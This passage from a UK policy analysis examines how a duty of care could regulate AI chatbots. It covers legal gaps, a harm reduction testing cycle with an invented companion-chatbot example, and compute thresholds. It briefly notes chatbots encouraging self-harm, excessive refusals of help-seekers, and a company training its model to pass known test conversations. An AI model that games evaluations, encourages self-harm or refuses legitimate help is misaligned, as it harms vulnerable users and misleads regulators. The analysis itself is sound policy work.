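The largest gap is in the use of chatbots at home. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two thirds of adults also use them, and that both children and adults turn to them for companionship. Section 6 does not protect these users at home, because they are not at work. The employer's duty towards people it does not employ is worded so broadly that a lawyer might try to apply it to a chatbot company's customers, but HSE treats its remit as covering the use of AI in workplaces.

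In 1987 Parliament extended section 6 to fairground equipment, so whoever designs a ride must make it safe for the members of the public who ride it as well as for staff. Perrin once compared social networks to theme parks, and Parliament could extend section 6 to chatbots in the same way, but it has not done so. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make safety rules for products, but it defines a product as a tangible item, which would include a talking toy but not a chatbot in a web browser. Carnegie UK pointed to consumer protection law as another possibility, but did not explain how it would work.

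The Online Safety Act does not cover many standalone chatbots. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it does not connect users with each other, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. These conditions have little to do with how dangerous a chatbot is. Ofcom mentions reports of chatbots that encouraged people to harm or kill themselves, and a companion chatbot could do that as easily without web search as with it. If a user posts a chatbot's answer on a forum, the Act treats it like any other user's post, but the Act may not apply when the chatbot gives the same answer in a private conversation.

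The main duties in the Online Safety Act may not cover a chatbot's output, even when the chatbot is part of a regulated social network. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out in *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* that those duties concern content from users, and that the output of a chatbot under the provider's control is not user-generated.

Ministers can now close part of this gap. Section 216A of the Online Safety Act, inserted by the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. The regulations could impose duties on how AI services are designed and operated, apply to services based abroad and give Ofcom enforcement powers. The 2026 Act became law on 29 April, according to Osborne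 Clarke's *Online Safety*, and also created offences aimed at AI tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

Ministers do not seem to have used the power yet. Reed Smith's tracker, *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, records no such regulations in its entries from late August to the end of October. The Secretary of State must report to Parliament on progress by 31 December 2026 unless draft regulations appear first. On 22 October Ofcom decided not to recommend adding chatbot content to the material from which the Act protects children, because new legislation may deal with it. One possible reason for delay, suggested by a lawyer's comment published by Pinsent Masons, is that Parliament designed the rules for social media and search, so chatbots would probably need a tailored set.

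The section 216A power would also leave out harm caused by legal content. A chatbot may produce nothing illegal when it encourages a lonely person to depend on it or agrees with someone's delusions, but a general duty of care would cover foreseeable harm of that kind.

A separate proposal would apply to developers directly. Elle Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government had tabled a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. This would help officials find risks, but would not by itself require companies to reduce them.

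### Whether a safety duty can apply to speech

Chatbots mostly produce words, so they revive an objection that the internet lawyer Graham Smith has pressed against Woods and Perrin since 2018. Open Rights Group's *Perrin and Woods Duty of Care* quotes it at length. Smith accepts that the owner of a football ground should repair crumbling terraces if fans are known to throw lumps of concrete at each other. But a platform that must prevent emotional harm, he argues, has to predict how one stranger's words will affect another. If the law sets a low threshold for harm, the platform will remove legitimate speech to be safe, so the duty will harm society in a new way while trying to correct an existing harm.

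Open Rights Group added that safety duties usually deal with harms that are clear when they happen and that nobody defends, whereas people do defend their right to say offensive things. The group also doubted whether a regulator that looks only at overall risk would notice when a company wrongly removed a particular post.

Woods and Perrin reply that the duty concerns design, an argument Woods repeated to the Communications and Digital Committee in November 2026. A platform can often reduce harm without judging anyone's opinions, for example by letting users block abusers before they make contact. This partly answers Smith. But a regulator has to decide what counts as harm before it can tell whether a design causes too much of it, and Smith thinks a safety regulator cannot make that decision well for lawful speech.

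When a company deploys its own model, it has trained the model that produces the words, so it is not policing a dispute between two customers. It can also test the model on thousands of simulated conversations before release, which no platform can do with its users. If the model encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts, the company looks much more like the owner of the crumbling terrace than a social network does, and it would be strange to excuse the company because the harm came in words.

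Part of Smith's objection still holds. He pointed out that even when one person directly injures another, lawyers disagree about which kinds of psychological harm the law should compensate. A sentence that comforts one user may distress another, and the company usually does not know who the user is. People also have an interest in receiving information. A developer worried about its duty might train the model to refuse all talk of suicide, which would fail novelists researching a character and users who want help.

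The argument that a duty of care regulates design rather than speech is also weaker for chatbots. A regulator can ask a social network for better blocking tools without setting rules for posts. With a chatbot, the most important design decision is how the model answers, so design standards will often be standards for what the model may say. The regulator could avoid approving individual answers by requiring the developer to measure how often the model encourages self-harm in realistic conversations, and how often it turns away people who ask for help, and to reduce both. But somebody would still have to decide which answers count as encouragement, and Parliament has given Ofcom little guidance on how to do that for lawful conversations.

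## How a regulator would check companies' processes in proportion to risk

Woods and Perrin wanted a regulator to settle in advance questions such as what counts as encouraging self-harm, by agreeing a test with companies, users and outside groups. The regulator would then use the test repeatedly to see whether the company was getting safer.

### The harm reduction cycle

Woods and Perrin took the method from pollution control and set it out in these steps:

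1. The regulator drafts a template for measuring harm, covering its scope, quantity and impact, and consults the public and the companies on it.
2. Each company measures the harm on its own service, adapting the template where necessary, and publishes the result as a baseline.
3. The company publishes an action plan, with a timescale and a forecast of how far harm will fall. Users, victims and charities comment on it, and the regulator tells the company whether it is good enough.
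4. The company measures again once the changes have had time to work.
5. If harm has fallen, the company makes a new plan that builds on what worked. If harm has risen or stayed the same, the company must act and plan again, and the regulator may decide that it has broken its duty of care.

Companies would count things that the regulator's code treats as likely to cause harm, such as a type of post or the way an algorithm recommends videos, rather than try to measure the effect on each user. A statistical sample would be enough.

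A company that measures the harm it causes has a reason to understate it. Woods and Perrin therefore wanted the regulator to have information-gathering powers like those of the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law. Carnegie UK Trust's *Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill*, which wrote the proposal up as draft legislation, would also have tried to stop companies destroying information to obstruct the regulator.

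The super-complaint was a safeguard in case the regulator was slow or missed a problem. Nominated advocacy groups could complain about a harmful aspect of a service, and under the draft Bill such a complaint could trigger a formal assessment.

Woods and Perrin proposed a maximum fine of €20 million or 4 per cent of annual global turnover, whichever was higher, as in data protection law. The Online Safety Act set a higher maximum of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. Woods and Perrin noted that companies routinely insure against many types of fine, so they also suggested making an offender display its offence on the screen its users see most. They cited a study of British financial companies in which the damage to reputation was nine times the fine.

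### An example: a companion chatbot for teenagers

Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) reports that 11 per cent of children aged 8 to 17 who have used AI have used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". Suppose a company runs a chatbot for this purpose and has a legal duty of care. The figures in the rest of this example are invented.

The regulator, the company, a suicide prevention charity and a group of teenagers agree on a test of 2,000 simulated conversations, in which software plays a teenager who brings up self-harm. Clinicians read the transcripts. A conversation fails if the chatbot encourages self-harm, describes a method or talks the simulated teenager out of seeking help. In another 500 conversations, the simulated teenager asks for help, and the clinicians count how often the chatbot refuses to discuss the subject.

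In the first test, 60 of the 2,000 conversations (3 per cent) fail, and the chatbot refuses 50 of the 500 requests for help. Most of the failures come late in long role-plays, when the chatbot stays in character and goes along with whatever the teenager says. The company turns off role-play for under-18s and retrains the model to offer a helpline. In the second test, only 10 conversations (0.5 per cent) fail, a drop far too large to be explained by chance. But the chatbot now refuses 90 of the 500 requests for help, so the regulator asks for a new plan to deal with the refusals.

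The cycle works well here because it shows the company where the fault lies and catches the side effect of the repair. But it has a weakness that is not specific to AI. Suppose a competitor's chatbot failed 0.3 per cent of the time in both tests. Harm has "stayed the same", so the competitor must plan again, although its chatbot was safer all along. Woods and Perrin could reply that the duty requires only what is reasonably practicable, but the regulator would then have to decide what failure rate is low enough, and the cycle gives it no way to do so.

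### Why one good test is not enough

The company might replace the underlying model the week after the second test, and the 0.5 per cent figure would no longer describe the product people use. Woods and Perrin let the regulator set the interval between measurements, which suits harm that builds up gradually. For a chatbot, requiring a new test whenever the company makes a significant change would make more sense. Their report already suggests that companies review the risks of significant revisions before releasing them.

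Testing before release is much easier for a chatbot than for a social network, because software can run 2,000 simulated conversations overnight. Clinicians could not read every transcript each time the company adjusted the chatbot's instructions, but they could check a sample graded by other software. If the company rents its model from a developer, it also needs the developer to warn it before changing anything.

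A company could train its chatbot to pass the conversations in the test, so the regulator would have to keep some of them secret and consult instead on the kinds of conversation to include.

A chatbot may give a safe answer once and a dangerous one the next time, even if nothing changes. A regulator that ran each conversation only once could not tell whether a safe answer was typical.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, has a measure that would help. It counts the proportion of cases that a system gets right on every one of *k* attempts, which researchers write as pass^*k*. Imagine two chatbots that both fail 0.5 per cent of the time. One always fails in the same 10 of the 2,000 conversations and never in the others. The other has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing in any conversation. Both would score about the same in a single run, but over ten runs they look very different:

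- The chatbot with fixed faults passes 99.5 per cent of the conversations every time.
- The chatbot with random faults passes 0.995^10, or about 95 per cent, every time.

The first company has ten faults to find and repair, while the second has a fault that could appear anywhere. A teenager who had a hundred such conversations with the second company's chatbot would have about a 40 per cent chance of encountering it.

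Repeated runs matter more for some models than for others. *CausalDS* (2026), which tests AI agents on data science, ran three models ten times each on 45 tasks. Repetition made little difference to the success rate of GPT-6 Astra, but single runs overstated the reliability of GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B. Even Astra was erratic when it had to estimate a range instead of a single figure. A regulator should therefore routinely ask for repeated runs, particularly from a company that has chosen a cheaper model.

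Simulated teenagers may also behave differently from real ones. The company could check a sample of real conversations, but teenagers confide in a companion chatbot partly because they think nobody else is reading. Woods and Perrin left private one-to-one communication out of their regime for social media. They also wanted companies to treat complaints as an early warning. That would work less well here, because a teenager drawn into self-harm by a chatbot is unlikely to complain.

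### Proportionality and thresholds

Woods and Perrin expected the regulator to ask more of a company when its service was riskier and when the company had more money and staff. Risk depends on how severe and likely the harm is, and on who uses the service. A site for adult football fans could allow aggressive language that would be unacceptable on a service open to children.

A start-up with three employees and a chatbot for lonely teenagers is small but high-risk. Under the 2019 proposal it would still owe a duty, just as the smallest sandwich shop must follow food hygiene rules. It could concentrate on the obvious serious risks, while a large company would also have to deal with lesser ones. The start-up would have to run the self-harm test, for example, but might leave a study of long-term emotional dependence until it had grown. The regulator would provide plain guidance and libraries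 of tested code, and would not normally impose severe penalties on a start-up at first.

These allowances would affect most companies under such a regime. Graham Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, cites a government estimate that the Act would cover 25,000 British service providers, 80 per cent of them with fewer than ten employees.

The main laws on advanced AI rely on fixed thresholds instead. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. A thousand chips, each performing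 10^15 operations a second, would take about four months to reach the European threshold and more than three years to reach the Californian one.

Computing power is a practical threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and because it singles out the few companies that can afford to build the most capable models. It is a reasonable first filter for dangers that grow with a model's general ability, such as help with cyberattacks. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. The EU partly allows for this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and by letting the developer of a model above it argue that the model poses none.

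Computing power is a poor guide to the companion chatbot's risk, because a small model that flatters a suicidal teenager may do more harm than a far larger one that helps engineers write code. Revenue shows what a company can afford, which is why Woods and Perrin took size into account, but it is a poor measure of danger. A new developer with a powerful model and hardly any sales, for example, would escape California's heaviest duties.

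A regulator could use computing power to decide which companies need close supervision for catastrophic risks, and hold the rest to a duty that varies with how the AI is actually used. That would be closer to what Woods and Perrin intended than either law, though it would give companies less certainty than a numerical threshold does.

### Who would regulate, and who would pay

In 2019 Woods and Perrin rejected a new regulator for social media mainly because it would take too long to set up. The government proposed Ofcom in December 2000, but it did not start work until the end of 2003, and setting it up cost £120 million in 2018 prices. Woods and Perrin therefore considered several existing bodies. HSE had more than 800 scientists and analysts and a strong record of reducing risk, but it lacked deep experience of online industries, so they chose Ofcom. They thought the work would cost in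 the low tens of millions of pounds and that larger companies would pay for most of it.

Carnegie UK preferred to have existing regulators oversee AI, because it thought a new regulator covering every sector would cause confusion. HSE would look at warehouse software, for instance, and the Financial Conduct Authority at a bank's lending model. If both systems ran on the same foundation model, each regulator might see only part of a fault, so Carnegie UK wanted regulators to have statutory powers to share information. Ofcom already had such powers, but could share information only with certain other regulators.

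Carnegie UK cited the 300 extra staff that Ofcom could recruit for online safety as an example of serious preparation. The Treasury was covering the cost until fees from the largest companies could repay it, and Carnegie UK wanted AI suppliers to pay in the same way. Even with funding, some regulators would struggle to hire AI specialists because they have to follow public sector pay scales. If ten regulators each needed 30 specialists, they would need as many people as Ofcom did and would compete with one another to hire them.

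Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman argue in *From Turing to Tomorrow* for a new regulator with the narrower job of overseeing the development of the most advanced AI. Existing regulators deal with AI where people use it, so none is clearly responsible for how a developer trains a frontier model or decides to release it. The proposed regulator would work from flexible principles, much as Woods and Perrin wanted.

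Carnegie UK's objection to a regulator for all AI is much weaker against this proposal, because a body that supervised a handful of developers would not need to interfere with HSE's work in warehouses or Ofcom's on companion chatbots. Woods and Perrin's reason for passing over HSE also supports the proposal, since no existing British regulator has deep experience of supervising the training of frontier models. Their worry about delay still applies. The government could shorten the wait by building on its AI Security Institute, which already tests models, but developers might cooperate less freely with testers who could fine them.

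### The Online Safety Act's record

The Online Safety Act is the closest thing to a trial of Perrin's model, and its early results are disappointing. Its duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children*, published in October 2026, found that the share of children who came across harmful content did not change significantly in the first nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026).

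Ofcom had published detailed figures in May from an online survey of children that it runs twice a year. It compared answers from March and April 2025, before the duties began, with answers from November and December, about four months after they began. The questions covered the four weeks before each survey.

| Children aged 11 to 17 who recalled seeing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any content on a list of harmful types | 70% | 73% |
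| The most harmful types, which services must keep from children | 30% | 31% |
| Bullying content | 58% | 62% |
| Inappropriate content that upset, scared or made them uncomfortable | 29% | 24% |

Ofcom suggested that the fall in upsetting content might reflect a reduction in the worst material, but this seems inconsistent with the flat figure for the most harmful types. The figures for age checks changed more. Among children who said a service had asked them to prove their age, the share who had met a check stronger than stating it rose from 25 to 43 per cent. Companies had evidently changed their practices, but children still came across about as much harmful content as before.

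The survey relies on children's memories, and it counts a child who saw one harmful post the same as a child who saw a hundred. It also has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether exposure would have risen without the Act. Sir Jeremy Wright made roughly this argument to the Communications and Digital Committee, saying that harms may be multiplying while regulation tries to keep up. He may be right, but if supporters can defend the regime whether harm falls or stays level, it needs a better measure of success.

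Ofcom has less experience with AI services. In November 2025 it fined Itai Tech, which ran a site for making fake nude images, £50,000 for failing to check users' ages. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of women and children. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the investigation in October. A chatbot can change completely in nine months, so an investigation this slow may punish past harm but will do little to guide the next version.

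According to the same October update, X had filed its first quarterly report on how it handles suspected hate and terror content that users flag. This regular reporting resembles Woods and Perrin's cycle, except that it covers X's response to complaints rather than how much of the content people see.

### Whether the fault lies with the model, the Act or Ofcom

Wright and Damian Collins, a former minister for the bill, mostly blame Ofcom. Wright told the committee that the Act allows Ofcom to do more than it is prepared to do. Collins said that Ofcom had denied that platforms have a duty to scan proactively for illegal content, although the Act requires them to prevent access to it. If Collins has read the Act correctly, that failure is not evidence against a duty of care. But both men helped create the Act, so they have some reason to prefer this explanation.

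Woods was more cautious, and thought it too early to judge because the codes of practice had come in late and enforcement had barely begun. She also observed that Ofcom had concentrated on measures the Act names. This is partly a criticism of the Act, which treats a company that follows Ofcom's codes as having complied. Under Carnegie UK Trust's draft Bill, the duty would have applied from the start, with or without codes, and a company could not have relied only on the measures Ofcom listed.

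But Woods's observation also raises a problem for the original model. If Ofcom needed explicit instructions before it would act, a shorter law with one general duty would have given it even fewer. The model depends on a confident regulator, and Parliament cannot make a regulator confident just by giving it more discretion.

The delays are also partly the model's fault. Woods and Perrin knew that normal consultation was too slow for the industry and hoped that the regulator could shorten it. Ofcom told the committee that it has to consult, gather robust evidence, take account of human rights law and hear companies' objections. Smith argues that any law that gives a regulator this much power needs such safeguards, so a regime of this kind was always likely to take years to put into practice.

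### Legal certainty

Smith's deeper objection is that companies should be able to work out in advance, with reasonable certainty, what the law requires of them. Users need this certainty too, because a platform unsure of its duties may remove lawful posts to be safe. Parliament therefore requires Ofcom's codes to be clear and detailed enough for companies to know what the measures involve in practice. Detailed codes go out of date, critics then demand more flexibility, and the flexible rules prove too vague. Smith calls this a "boom and bust cycle" and fears that Parliament will keep repeating it. The government's planned ban on social media for under-16s looks like a swing back towards fixed rules.

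The draft Bill would have imposed a general duty on companies without waiting for the codes, so they would have had to obey it before anyone had told them what it meant. Employers have had an equally general duty since 1974, but they can now draw on fifty years of guidance and court decisions, while AI companies would start with almost none.

An agreed test would give the companion chatbot's developer a good deal of the certainty that Smith wants. The developer would know which conversations count as failures, how many times to run them and, if the regulator was willing to name one, what failure rate to aim for. The test would not cover a harm that nobody had thought to include, so the company would still have to guess whether the regulator would later call that harm foreseeable. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to guess far more often, because it cannot agree a test for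 every use its customers might find.
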